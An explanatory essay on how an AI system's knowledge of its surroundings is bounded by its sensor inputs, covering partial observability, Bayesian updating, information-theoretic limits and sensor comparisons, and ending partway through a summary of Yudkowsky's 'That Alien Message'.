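# How far AI systems' knowledge of their environment is limited by their sensor inputs

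## Sensors, readings and beliefs about the world

An artificial intelligence (AI) system learns about its present surroundings only through its inputs. A robot receives camera images, sound, and distance or position signals. A software agent, a program that works through a task on a computer over many steps, receives text, screenshots and the results that its tools return. The system has to work out what is going on around it from these inputs and from what its design and training supplied beforehand. Robotics and operations research (the mathematics of decision-making) have studied this situation for decades, and much of their vocabulary applies to current AI models with little change.

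"Knowledge" here means reliable estimates. A robot knows that the pavement is clear if its estimate "clear" is based on its inputs and such estimates are right about as often as its stated confidence implies. This definition leaves open the separate, disputed question of whether any machine understands what a pavement is.

### From the street to the decision

Suppose a delivery robot has to decide whether there is an obstacle ahead. The *state* is the set of facts that matter for that decision, in this case whether there is a box on the pavement, how far away it is and whether it is moving. A *sensor* is a device or software source whose output depends on the state, such as the robot's forward camera. A *reading* is one output of the sensor, here a single frame. The *input channel* is the hardware and software between the camera and the AI model that sample the frames, shrink them, select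 some and encode them as numbers. The system combines this input with its prior expectations to form an *estimate* of the state. It uses the estimate to choose an *action*, either braking or continuing, and the robot's position after that action determines where the next reading is taken.

A software agent has the same structure. Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent that has to decide whether to pay a refund.

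| | Delivery robot | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Whether a box lies on the pavement, and where | Whether the shop has already paid this refund |
| Sensor | Forward camera | Database lookup tool |
| Reading | One image frame | The text that the lookup returns |
| Input channel | Sampling, shrinking and encoding of frames | Cutting long results to length, formatting, choosing what stays in memory |
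| Estimate | "Probably a box, about four metres ahead" | "Probably no refund yet" |
| Action | Brake or roll on | Pay or decline |

Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* counts keystrokes, file contents and network packets as the sensory inputs of a software agent. It also says that an agent's choice can depend on anything it has perceived so far, but not on anything it hasn't perceived. Poole and Mackworth's *Agents Situated in Environments* gives a longer list of influences (prior knowledge, stimuli from the environment, past experience, goals and abilities) but reaches the same limit, because a fact that affects none of these cannot affect the agent's action.

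Research on agents built on large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, now also separates the true state of the environment from the agent's observations of it. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) treats database contents and user preferences as the true state, and user messages and tool output as the observations. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) treats the tools as part of the environment, so the agent receives only the tool descriptions and whatever the tools return. The result of a database lookup is a reading that can differ from what the database contains, although it is easy to mistake for the database itself.

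### Different states, same reading

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with the example of a robot in a large office building. The robot sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner, or a T-junction for an L-junction. Even with a map, it cannot determine its location from a single observation. This condition, in which sensor readings do not determine the state, is called *partial observability*.

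LaValle (2020), in *Sensors*, gives the exact version. A sensor consists of a set of possible readings and a mapping $h$ from states to readings. For a reading $y$, the *preimage* is the set of all states that would have produced it:

$$H(y) = \{x : h(x) = y\}$$

A sensor reading narrows the state of the world down to the reading's preimage, the set of states that would produce it. To narrow the state further, the system needs other information. LaValle's examples use whole numbers as states. A sensor that reports only "odd" or "even" leaves every second number possible. A sign sensor identifies zero exactly but otherwise reports only whether the number is positive or negative. A "null" sensor returns the same reading in every state, so the preimage of that reading includes every state.

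Noise makes preimages larger, but readings can be ambiguous without it. Roboticists call it *perceptual aliasing* when different scenes produce the same observation. *Robust Active Perception via Data-association aware Belief Space planning* (2016) defines an exact form, in which the noise-free observations are identical, possibly from different viewpoints. Two identical office doors on different floors are an example. A cleaner image of the door would not help a robot tell them apart, but seeing the floor number would.

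Russell and Norvig name two causes of partial observability: noisy or inaccurate sensors, and parts of the state that are missing from the sensor data. Their automated taxi cannot see what other drivers are thinking, however good its cameras. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) gives a software example in which a command to turn off the lights works 90% of the time, and network delay or a system error leaves them on the other 10%. If the agent's only reading is "command sent", it receives the same text whether the lights are off or on.

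With memory, a system can work out some of what a single reading leaves open. Kaelbling and colleagues show this with four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. The other three look identical. A robot starts with an equal probability of being on square 1, 2 or 4. When it tries to move east, it succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise moves west, but it stays put if a wall blocks it. After it tries to move east once and does not see the goal, the probabilities become 10% for square 1, 45% for square 2 and 45% for square 4. After it tries again and still does not see the goal, the probability for square 4 rises to about 74%. Although the two readings were identical, the robot has learned where it probably is by combining them with the record of its moves.

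The estimate in that example is a distribution over states, which the literature calls a *belief state*. Keeping only the most likely state would discard the uncertainty, which the system needs when choosing an action. A robot that is almost sure it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor should look for a sign, and it can only choose to do so if the estimate keeps both possibilities. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore split the system into a state estimator, which updates the belief after each action and reading, and a policy, which picks an action from the belief. If the estimator works correctly, the current belief contains all the information in past readings that is relevant to the present state.

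It is less clear where an LLM agent keeps its belief. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* uses the full history of messages and tool results as the belief state, so the model must draw the right conclusions from that history every time. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) claims that LLM agents perform poorly when the environment becomes partially observable. It uses a separate program to compute the probabilities and shows the LLM only those, not the raw history. That design needs an explicit model of how the environment behaves and how it produces readings, which many real tasks don't have.

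### What training supplies and what the inputs supply

A system's information comes from two sources. Training, design and instructions supply a *prior*, which is what the system treats as likely before the current reading. The inputs supply evidence about this place at this moment. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 19.1*, show a learner turning prior knowledge and past data into a model offline, and a reasoner combining that model with observations online.

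Hyvärinen explains in *Perception as construction of the world* that a neural network's prior is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In his example, people can't see through a wall but still have a vague idea of what is behind it, perhaps another room or the street. Similarly, a delivery robot can learn from training that there is probably pavement around the next corner. But it can't learn from training on past streets that someone put a box there ten minutes ago. It can only know about the box if the box affects one of its inputs or someone passes on the information.

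An agent can also act on a prior alone, without using current sensor readings. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. Its behaviour has a built-in assumption that the ball is still there, which is usually true.

### What an alarm is worth

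Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a prior with a reading. For the robot's obstacle detector:

$$P(\text{obstacle} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{obstacle}) \; P(\text{obstacle})}{P(\text{alarm})}$$

The bar means "given". The rule is useful because the robot needs the quantity on the left, and engineers can measure the first factor on the right. For example, they can put a box in front of the robot a thousand times and count the alarms. Lecture slides from the University of Washington state more generally that knowledge from cause to effect is often easier to get than knowledge from effect to cause.

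Suppose an obstacle is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and the detector catches 95% of obstacles but raises a false alarm on 2% of clear stretches. In a million checks, it would sound for 950 of the 1,000 obstacles and for 19,980 of the 999,000 clear stretches. About 4.5% of those 20,930 alarms would be genuine.

This figure is lower than people tend to expect because the 95% applies only when there is an obstacle, and there hardly ever is one. An alarm still raises the probability of an obstacle about 45-fold from its starting value of 1 in 1,000. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to roughly 1 in 20,000.

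In an exercise from the University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03*, a robot uses a camera to judge whether a door is open. The camera is a much worse sensor, registering "open" for 60% of open doors and 20% of closed ones. Yet one "open" reading raises the probability that the door is open from 50% to 75%, because the starting odds were even. The same sensor output can justify very different conclusions in different places, so the 1-in-1,000 figure has to fit the street where the robot is driving.

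If the detector sounds a second time, 95% of the 950 true alarms repeat, leaving 902.5. Of the 19,980 false alarms, 2% repeat, leaving about 400. The probability of an obstacle is now about 69%, and a third alarm would raise it to 99%.

This arithmetic assumes that if we already know whether there is an obstacle, the first alarm doesn't help predict the second. But real false alarms often have a cause that may still be there in the next frame. If half of them come from something lasting, such as a wet manhole cover that sets off the detector every time, and half from passing noise, the chance that a false alarm repeats is 51% instead of 2%, and the probability of an obstacle after two alarms is about 8%. If the second alarm occurs only because the software processed the same frame twice, the probability stays at 4.5%.

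The number of readings a system takes is a poor measure of how much it has learned. A camera that records thirty frames a second can capture the same evidence thirty times, and a second sensor that fails for different reasons may add more information than all of those frames. Software agents have the same problem when they look up a claim on two websites that both copied it from a third.

How confident an agent must be before it acts depends on the consequences of its actions. Braking for a box that isn't there delays a robot by a few seconds, so it may well be right to brake when the probability of a box is 4.5%. Kaelbling and colleagues work through a starker case, in which an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 and gives the correct side 85% of the time. The best long-run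 policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, when it is about 97% confident of the tiger's location. If listening is only 65% reliable, the difference has to be five.

### Three ways an inference can fail

If the robot hits the box, the crash alone does not show why its estimate was wrong, and the possible explanations require different repairs.

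A robot may miss a box because information about the box never reached its model. The box may have been behind a hedge, the scene may have been too dark for the camera, or the input channel may have shrunk the image until the box was smaller than a pixel. A better model with the same inputs could improve on this only by having a better prior. Otherwise, the robot needs another sensor, another viewpoint or a channel that discards less information.

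A system can also receive information and not use it, as when a box is plainly visible in the frames that reach a robot's model and the robot drives on. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for this failure inside three fairly small open models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and GPT-OSS-20B. In one test, an agent moved through a five-by-five grid, seeing only the four neighbouring cells but keeping the cells it had seen earlier in memory. They scored each move by the shortest path on the part of the map revealed so far, so a wrong move could not be blamed on cells the agent had never seen. They then trained a *probe*, a simple readout of the network's internal activity, to rank the moves. In 34% to 58% of the grid states, depending on the model, the model chose a worse move while the probe picked the best one. The reverse happened in fewer than 2%.

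These figures show that the inputs contained the information the models needed and that the models' internal activity encoded much of it. They are weaker evidence about what the models could have done with that information. A probe finds what a researcher can extract, which may not be in a form that later parts of the network can use. When Luo and colleagues shifted the internal activity along the probe's direction, the effect on the choice of move was limited and inconsistent. A different intervention, learned from how the activity naturally shifts when the values of the moves change, worked more reliably.

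In the remaining case, the input was false. The camera delivered a sharp picture of an open street because it was pointing at a mirror. Poole and Mackworth's section *Uncertainty* counts such misleading stimuli as a form of partial observability, alongside states that look alike. A reading can be false without an attacker or a broken device. LaValle describes a sensor that perfectly measures the state as it was some steps ago, so its output can be false about the present. The refund agent has the same problem if its lookup tool returns yesterday's copy of the database.

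An investigator can often tell that a system failed to use information in its input by replaying the recording to a person or a stronger model. If they find an object the system missed, the input contained enough information to find it. False input is harder to detect this way because the recording looks normal, so investigators usually need a second source of information.

The boundaries between the cases are somewhat blurred. A false alarm from the obstacle detector is also a false input, but Bayes' rule can account for it because the calculation includes its 2% rate. LaValle gives an example without such a rate, in which interference may add zero or one before an odd/even sensor gives its reading. If the frequency of the interference is unknown, the reading is worthless because either reading is possible for every number. If probabilities are attached to the interference, the same sensor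 may become useful.

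## Limits that hold for any algorithm

If a robot misses a box because no information about the box reached its model, a better model will not help much. Information theory, the mathematics of measuring and transmitting information, makes this precise by setting limits that depend on the sensor and the task but not on the algorithm.

### Processing cannot add information

The theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a state $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its *entropy* is

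$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Four equally likely positions have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. An obstacle that is present in 1 of 1,000 checks has an entropy of only about 0.011 bits, because the answer is nearly always no. The *mutual information* between the state and a reading $Y$ is the average amount by which the reading lowers this uncertainty:

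$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

Here $H(X\mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after the reading. The obstacle detector from the previous section provides about 0.005 bits per check, a little under half of the uncertainty before the reading.

Now suppose the system forms an estimate $Z$ from the reading and has no other access to the state. Anyone who already has the reading learns nothing more about the state from the estimate, so $I(X;Z\mid Y) = 0$. We can split the information that the reading and the estimate jointly carry in two ways:

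$$I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z\mid Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y\mid Z)$$

The second term in the first split is zero, and the last term cannot be negative. It follows that

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

This is the *data processing inequality*, which also applies to every stage of the input channel. Shrinking an image or truncating a tool result may lose some information about the state, and no later stage can recover that information from the reduced version alone.

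$Y$ can stand for everything the system has received since it was switched on, not just a single frame, so the inequality does not rule out gains from memory or from taking another look. Processing can still be useful. Sharpening a photograph adds no information about the scene, but it may make a number plate legible to a person or program that could not read it before.

The inequality also doesn't cap accuracy. If the street is clear in 99.9% of checks, a robot that always concludes "clear" is right 99.9% of the time, even though there are zero bits of mutual information between its estimate and the state of the street. Its accuracy comes entirely from the prior probability that the street is clear, and it is wrong whenever there is a box.

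### How much a signal can carry

A noisy physical signal can only deliver information at a limited rate. Its *channel capacity*, in bits per second, is

$$C = B\log_2(1 + S/N)$$

where $B$ is the width of the frequency band in hertz and $S/N$ is the ratio of signal power to noise power. The blogger billjackson7, in *Interface bound agents #3*, combines this formula with the data processing inequality and concludes that an agent's estimate can gain at most $C$ bits per second about the true state, however intelligent the agent is.

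That is right under the formula's assumptions, which the post doesn't list. The signal has to stay within the band and have a limited average power. The noise has to be Gaussian (bell-curve distributed), independent of the signal and equally strong across the band. With other kinds of noise of the same power, the capacity can be higher. Only a carefully coded transmission gets close to $C$, and the sounds of a street aren't coded for a microphone, so a real sensor will usually deliver much less information about the state than its capacity.

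A digital system also reads the signal only at certain moments. According to the *sampling theorem*, $f$ evenly spaced samples per second determine a signal completely if it contains only frequencies below $f/2$. The theorem assumes exact samples that continue indefinitely, so in practice engineers leave some margin. The blog post applies the theorem to audio. At 100 samples per second, a system can capture frequencies below 50 Hz. This is enough for fast Morse code but not for speech, which lies at roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz. At 8,000 samples per second, the limit is 4,000 Hz, which is enough for intelligible speech at telephone quality. If the signal is a thousand times as powerful as the noise in both cases, the capacities are about 500 and 40,000 bits per second.

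Sampling too slowly makes high frequencies look like lower ones. A 330 Hz tone sampled 100 times a second produces the same numbers as a 30 Hz tone, so no software can tell from the samples which one was playing. Engineers therefore usually filter out the high frequencies before sampling, which removes the ambiguity but also removes any speech at those frequencies.

The sampling theorem gives a rate that is sufficient when all we know about a signal is its highest frequency. A system that knows more about the signal's structure may need fewer samples. Suppose there is no filter and the system knows that the sound is either a 310 Hz tone or a 330 Hz tone. At 100 samples per second these appear as 10 Hz and 30 Hz tones, so the system can tell them apart, although both are far above the 50 Hz limit. *Compressed sensing* applies to signals that consist of a few components from a large known set,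 and recovers them from far fewer measurements than sampling at the theorem's rate would take. In both cases the additional knowledge must come from a source other than the samples, and if it is wrong the reconstruction will be wrong too.

These rates matter most when the world keeps changing. billjackson7 describes a robot that has to arrange ten objects on an eight-by-eight grid. Specifying the target arrangement takes 60 bits, so a robot that can issue only one bit of commands per second needs at least a minute. If vibration shifts the objects within about ten seconds, the robot can never finish. Perception is limited in the same way. A robot that receives one bit per second about ten objects, each equally likely to be on any of the 64 squares, needs a minute to locate them all, and most will have moved by then.

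### From bits to errors

An engineer usually needs to know how often the robot will be wrong, and bits don't answer that directly. *Fano's inequality* gives a partial answer. Suppose there are $M$ possible states and the system's guess is wrong with probability $e$. We can divide what remains uncertain after the reading into whether the guess is wrong and, if so, which of the other $M-1$ states is the true one. The uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong is at most $h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$ bits. The uncertainty about the other states is at most $\log_2(M-1)$ bits, and it arises only in a fraction $e$ of cases. Therefore

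$$H(X\mid Y) \le h(e) + e\log_2(M-1)$$

If a robot is equally likely to be in any of four positions along a corridor, there are two bits of uncertainty about its position. A sensor that provides one bit of information about the position leaves one bit of uncertainty. Fano's inequality then requires $h(e) + e\log_2(M-1) \ge 1$, where $e$ is the probability of naming the wrong position, $M=4$ is the number of positions and $h$ is the binary entropy function. This requires $e$ to be at least about 0.19, so any algorithm that relies on this sensor will name the wrong position at least about 19% of the time.

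The robot may do far worse than the 19% limit. A sensor that reports only "left half" or "right half" provides exactly one bit, but two positions remain equally likely after every reading, so the robot guesses wrong 50% of the time. To reach the limit, a sensor that also provides one bit would have to name the correct position 81% of the time and spread its mistakes evenly over the other three.

If the robot only has to know which half of the corridor it is in, the comparison reverses, because the left/right sensor is always correct while the noisy locator gives a position in the wrong half about 13% of the time. Which sensor is better therefore depends on whether it provides the information the task requires, not just on how many bits it provides.

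### Telling two situations apart

For a choice between two situations there is an exact formula. Let $p_0(y)$ and $p_1(y)$ be the probabilities of reading $y$ in each situation. Their *total variation distance* is half the sum of the differences:

$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |p_0(y) - p_1(y)|$$

It is 0 if the two situations produce every reading equally often and 1 if they have no reading in common. If both situations are equally likely beforehand, the best rule is to choose whichever makes the actual reading more probable. That rule is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y \max(p_0(y), p_1(y))$, which equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+TV)$. The lowest possible average error is therefore

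$$e_{\min} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - TV)$$

The door camera from the previous section has "open" rates of 60% and 20%, which give a total variation distance of 0.4. A system that starts with even odds and takes one reading will therefore be wrong at least 30% of the time. With three independent readings, the minimum error rate drops to about 23%.

If the two distributions are identical, $TV$ is 0 and the system can do no better than toss a coin. More readings don't help if the distributions over whole sequences of readings are also identical.

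With unequal priors, the lowest possible error is $\sum_y \min(\pi_0 p_0(y), \pi_1 p_1(y))$, where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the prior probabilities. Even after an alarm from the obstacle detector, "clear" is the more probable answer, at 95.5%. A system that only minimises its number of errors would therefore ignore the detector and be wrong in 0.1% of checks, the same as with no sensor. The detector is still useful for deciding when to brake, because missing an obstacle and braking unnecessarily have different consequences. Any measure of how useful a sensor is must therefore include the consequences of the robot's actions.

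### A ceiling on what a robot can achieve

Majumdar and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Performance Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control and Policy Learning*, did this for robots in general. Their motivating question was whether a self-driving car with only cameras has a safety limit that no software could overcome. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, extended the method. Its central quantity is the *task-relevant information potential*, and for a single decision the calculation goes as follows.

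1. Score every combination of state and action with a reward between 0 and 1. For example, a collision scores 0 and safe passage scores 1.
2. Find $R^\perp$, the highest average reward that a robot could achieve without looking, by always taking the same action.
3. Calculate $I$, the mutual information between the reading and the state.
4. Find the largest $p$ for which $D(p\,\|\,R^\perp) \le I$. This $p$ is the task-relevant information potential, and no policy can have a higher average reward.

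$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For two events with probabilities $p$ and $q$ it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This limit follows from comparing the real world with an imagined one in which the sensor produces the same mix of readings, but independently of the state. No policy can earn an average reward above $R^\perp$ in the imagined world, because the readings carry no information about the state. The divergence between the two worlds is $I$. Rewards are computed from states and readings, and such processing cannot increase the divergence. Therefore, $I$ limits how far the average reward in the real world can exceed $R^\perp$.

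How much the information can help depends heavily on the task. With 0.1 bits, a robot that would succeed 25% of the time without looking can reach at most about 42%, and one that would succeed 90% of the time can reach at most about 99%. In the corridor example, where $R^\perp$ is 25% and $I$ is 1 bit, the method gives the same 81% ceiling as Fano's inequality. Majumdar and colleagues also allow other measures of divergence in place of Kullback–Leibler. With total variation, the method reproduces the formula for two equally likely situations. Every choice gives a valid ceiling, so an engineer can calculate several and keep the lowest.

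For tasks with several steps, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step, it combines the upper limit on later rewards with the information the sensor could provide at that moment. It does this for every sequence of actions the robot might have taken by then.

Majumdar and colleagues tried the method on three problems. One of them, the *lava problem*, has five squares in a row, with the goal on the third and lava on the fifth. The robot starts on one of the four safe squares, with equal probability, and has five time steps. It scores 1 for each step at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere. If it moves left, right and right, it reaches the goal from every starting square and averages 3.425 points without any sensor. For a sensor that returns random squares, the method gives an upper bound of 3.5, about 2% above the score of this blind plan. By the same scoring,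 a robot that always knew its square would average 4.1, only 0.675 points more than the blind plan, because the blind plan already does well.

Erdmann and Mason showed in 1988 that a robot can complete certain manipulation tasks with no sensor readings, a result cited in *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues, 2023).

In the ball-catching task, by contrast, no blind plan works well, because the ball is equally likely to drift left or right. The robot moves along the ground at up to 0.4 metres per second and scores more the closer it stays to a point below the falling ball. Majumdar and colleagues compared the ceiling with the score of a standard controller that estimated the ball's position from noisy readings. As they increased the noise, the controller's score fell in much the same way as the ceiling and stayed below it. With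 a noiseless sensor, the controller scored above the ceiling for a sensor at noise scale 1, so no algorithm using the noisier sensor could match that score. At noise scale 1, the standard deviation is half a metre for the ball's sideways position and 0.75 metres per second for its sideways speed.

In the third problem, a robot faces six randomly placed cylinders and chooses one of ten paths. It measures distances along a number of rays, and its average reward is the probability of getting through without a collision. For a sensor with five rays, the ceiling on this probability was 0.79, with 95% confidence. A neural network that used 50 rays achieved about 0.86. One policy above 0.79 is enough to show that the 50-ray sensor is better for this task, even though the network was small and trained on only 5,000 simulated scenes. Similarly, a network using a sensor with a 1.5-metre range exceeded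 the ceiling for a 0.9-metre range.

The proof can show that the 50-ray sensor is better, but not that the two sensors are equally good. If the 50-ray network had scored 0.75, the network might have been poor, or the ceiling might have been higher than any score the five-ray sensor could achieve.

### Good control leaves the sensor less to report

In problems with many steps, the ceiling can be far too high. Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, attribute this to the earlier method's use of the states that the robot would reach without feedback to calculate how much information the sensor provides. For example, if nobody steers a car, its position might vary by 10 metres, and a position sensor with an error of 1 metre (both as standard deviations of bell curves) would provide about 3.3 bits per reading. A good driver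 keeps the car within about 10 centimetres of its lane, and then the same sensor provides only about 0.007 bits per reading. The earlier method uses the larger figure even for the good driver.

Pacelli and Theodorou work with costs instead of rewards, so their bound is a floor on the lowest achievable cost $J^\star$. It has the form

$$J^\star \ge \max_{\beta>0}\left\{\min_u\left[F_\beta(u) + r(u)\right] - \frac{\bar I}{\beta}\right\}$$

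Here $u$ is a sequence of actions chosen without sensor input, and $r(u)$ is the cost of the actions themselves. $F_\beta(u)$ is a kind of average over the cost of the states that $u$ leads to. As $\beta$ increases, it gives more weight to runs whose cost is low by luck. $\bar I$ is a limit on the total information from the sensor, in nats (about 1.44 bits each), and the last term subtracts the most that this information could reduce the cost.

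They then let the cost determine $\bar I$. If the cost rises at least as fast as the square of the distance from the target, a controller with a low total cost must keep the state close to the target, which limits how much information the sensor can provide. Let $\Phi(J)$ be the floor on cost given the information available at cost $J$. A higher cost allows more information, so $\Phi$ falls as $J$ rises, and there is exactly one value at which $J = \Phi(J)$. No controller can achieve a lower cost, because it would need more information than the sensor could provide with the state so close to the target.

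The method also handles unbounded costs and continuous actions. The earlier method allows neither, so it does not apply to the linear test problem, in which a controller uses noisy readings to try to hold a randomly drifting number near zero for 100 steps. The lowest possible cost in this problem is known exactly. The new method's lower bound is more than half of that cost when the sensor's noise is about 2, and more than 80% of it when the noise is about 10.

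Those are very poor sensors for this problem. Without any control, the number would vary by only about 0.32, so a noise level of 2 is already about six times the variation the sensor is supposed to measure. The floor is closest to the true value where the sensor hardly matters. It is still useful for ruling out a bad sensor, but it is less useful for choosing between two good ones.

The other test uses a *Dubins car*, a simple model of a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car has to follow a figure of eight using a sensor that reports its position but not its heading. At a noise level of 0.1, the new floor was about 10% of the cost that a standard controller achieved. When Pacelli and Theodorou instead used the information from uncontrolled driving, the floor was negative, which is uninformative because costs cannot be negative. The best possible cost for this car is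 unknown but lies between the floor and the controller's result, so the gap could be mostly due to either a poor controller or a floor that is too low. The guarantee on the computed floor is also approximate, because it relies on a property of the problem that they estimated from random samples.

### Comparing sensors without a task

Sometimes one sensor can replace another for every task. For example, a sensor that reports a whole number can replace one that reports only "odd" or "even", because a line of code can convert its readings. Roboticists say the whole-number sensor can *simulate* the odd/even sensor. Any policy that works with odd/even readings will also work with the converted ones.

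LaValle (2019), in *Sensor Lattices*, arranges all possible sensor models into a hierarchy based on which sensors can simulate which others. A noiseless sensor divides the states into groups that produce the same reading, and it can simulate another sensor if each of its groups fits inside one of the other's. A sensor that reports the exact state is at the top, and one that always gives the same reading is at the bottom. *Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (2022) explains that two sensors that divide the states in the same way are equivalent even if their readings look completely different, as with a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer.

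Most pairs of sensors cannot be ranked, because neither sensor can simulate the other. For example, a sensor that reports whether a number is odd or even cannot simulate one that reports whether it is positive or negative, or vice versa. This is why Majumdar and colleagues preferred to compare sensors on a given task.

When a sensor is noisy, the groups of states compatible with each reading overlap. Zhang and Shell (2021), in *Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred*, describe a robot that can be in position 1, 2 or 3, and whose satellite positioning gives either the true position or one next to it. A reading of 2 is then compatible with all three positions. They distinguish ambiguity due to several states producing the same reading from ambiguity due to noise. The size of a group shows the first, and the overlap between groups shows the second.

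Zhang and Shell ask what a robot can guarantee in the worst case, which depends on its least precise reading. Suppose a robot has to turn left at one junction and right at another, and its sensor sometimes identifies the junction but otherwise reports only "junction". The precise readings improve the robot's average performance, but they don't guarantee that it will turn correctly, because in the worst case the sensor reports only "junction" every time.

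A precise sensor can still leave nearly everything about its environment unknown. In *Filtering and Planning in Information Spaces*, LaValle gives the example of a pad at the entrance to a car park that reliably detects when a car has driven over it. The pad doesn't reveal the type of car, its speed or its exact path, but that one bit is enough to open the barrier. LaValle recommends first asking what information the task requires, instead of trying to reconstruct as much of the world as possible.

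### Moving to find out

In control theory, a state is *observable* if a robot's history is enough to reconstruct it. Sakcak, Weinstein and LaValle, in *The Limits of Learning and Planning*, define this history as the robot's initial information together with every action and reading so far. A quantity is *unobservable* if it could have different values without changing the readings. For example, a robot that measures only its own movements can never work out where it started, because every reading would be the same if its whole route were shifted ten metres north.

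Whether a quantity is observable can depend on what the robot does. The sensor on the Dubins car reports only position, so a parked car's readings are the same whichever way it faces. Once the car moves, two positions give an estimate of its heading, which improves as the distance between them increases. If each position has an error of 0.1 metres, two readings a metre apart determine the heading to within about 8 degrees. Two readings 0.1 metres apart, the distance the simulated car covers in one step, give very little information about the heading.

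*Active sensing* means choosing actions for the information they will produce. Software agents can do it too. Suppose an agent has to know whether its access to a database is read-only. Looking up records will never settle this, because lookups return the same results either way, but one attempt to write a test record will. Unlike passive observation, the attempt may also change the database.

Active sensing changes which readings a system receives, but the data processing inequality still applies to the new history of readings. Active sensing can also conflict with the task. In Pacelli and Theodorou's analysis, a controller that holds the state steady gets little information from its sensor, so a robot may have to depart from the best course it knows to learn something. Movement also cannot settle every question. If two buildings are identical in every room and corridor, any given route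 produces the same readings in both, so a robot that starts in one without knowing which will never find out from the inside.

### Bounds need a model of the sensor

Calculating any of these limits requires a model of how probable each sensor reading is in each state. The control bounds also require a model of the task and of how the state changes. If the sensor model overstates the noise or omits a source of information, a real system can exceed the calculated limit. For example, a designer might assume that a camera cannot detect a car around a corner, when the car's headlights reflect off a shop window. The opposite mistake is less serious, because if the real readings are a degraded version of the modeled ones, the limit still holds but is higher than necessary. Majumdar and colleagues leave inaccurate sensor models to future work.

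In the general case, the method needs a formula for the probability of a reading in a given state. Such a formula is feasible for ten distance measurements with a known error rate, but nobody has one for all the images a camera might record of a busy junction.

The number of action sequences is another obstacle. In the ball-catching problem, nine possible speeds over five steps give 59,049 sequences. A car that chose among nine steering angles ten times a second would have $9^{100}$ possible sequences after ten seconds. Pacelli and Theodorou avoid listing the sequences, but they assume bell-curve noise in the sensor and a known model of the vehicle, and their example has only one car.

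In the obstacle problem, the state is twelve numbers, the coordinates of six stationary cylinders, and the robot makes a single decision. Road driving involves other people's movements, weather and thousands of decisions per trip. No bound of this kind has yet settled a problem of that size, so the question about camera-only cars that motivated the work is still open.

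## What prior knowledge adds to a few observations

How much an observer can learn from an observation depends on what the observer already knows. For example, a person who knows what Portuguese road signs look like can tell that a holiday photograph shows Portugal, while a person who doesn't will miss this. People disagree about how far knowledge and intelligence can make up for scant input. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that an ideal reasoner could learn far more from a few video frames than people suppose. His critics reply that the frames contain no usable evidence of some facts.

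### Background knowledge in the inequality

Let $W$ stand for everything the system has from training, design and instructions. If it forms its estimate $Z$ from the reading $Y$ and this background, the data processing inequality applies to the two together:

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y,W) = I(X;W) + I(X;Y\mid W)$$

The first term on the right is the information the background alone gives about the present state. The second is the information the reading adds once the system has the background, and it can be much larger than $I(X;Y)$, the information the reading gives by itself.

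Suppose a warehouse door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, and a lamp shows which by glowing red or green. Red means "locked" in half of all warehouses and "unlocked" in the other half. A robot can't learn anything about whether the door is locked from seeing the lamp alone or from knowing the local convention alone. With both, it can work out whether the door is locked, which is one bit of information.

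The lamp and the convention are each uninformative alone but informative together, so inspecting a reading in isolation can't establish that it is uninformative. But suppose the robot wants to know whether someone is standing behind the door. If the lamp and the robot's background knowledge, even combined, have no statistical connection with that, the background provides no information about it and the lamp adds none. Training can make a small reading informative, but it can't supply a fact about the present when the reading and the background contain no information about it.

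Neither term depends on how intelligent the system is. Information theory treats everything that follows logically from a system's information as information it already has, however long it would take to work out. Real systems differ enormously in how many of these consequences they can find, so a more intelligent system can come much closer to the limit without changing it.

### Yudkowsky's webcam

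Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. The system might still favor Newton's theory, but it would be actively considering Einstein's. It might even think of Einstein's theory from the first frame, if it saw how a blade of grass bends.

The essay makes the case through a story. On an Earth where people as brilliant as Einstein are common, stars begin to flicker in a binary pattern, one bit per second. After about seven weeks, the 4,194,304 bits received form a grid. After years of analysis, the two leading theories are that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by fixed rules). A second grid arrives ten years later and rules out the known automaton theories.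 The third forces a major revision because it is the first to contain information about acceleration. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as predicted.

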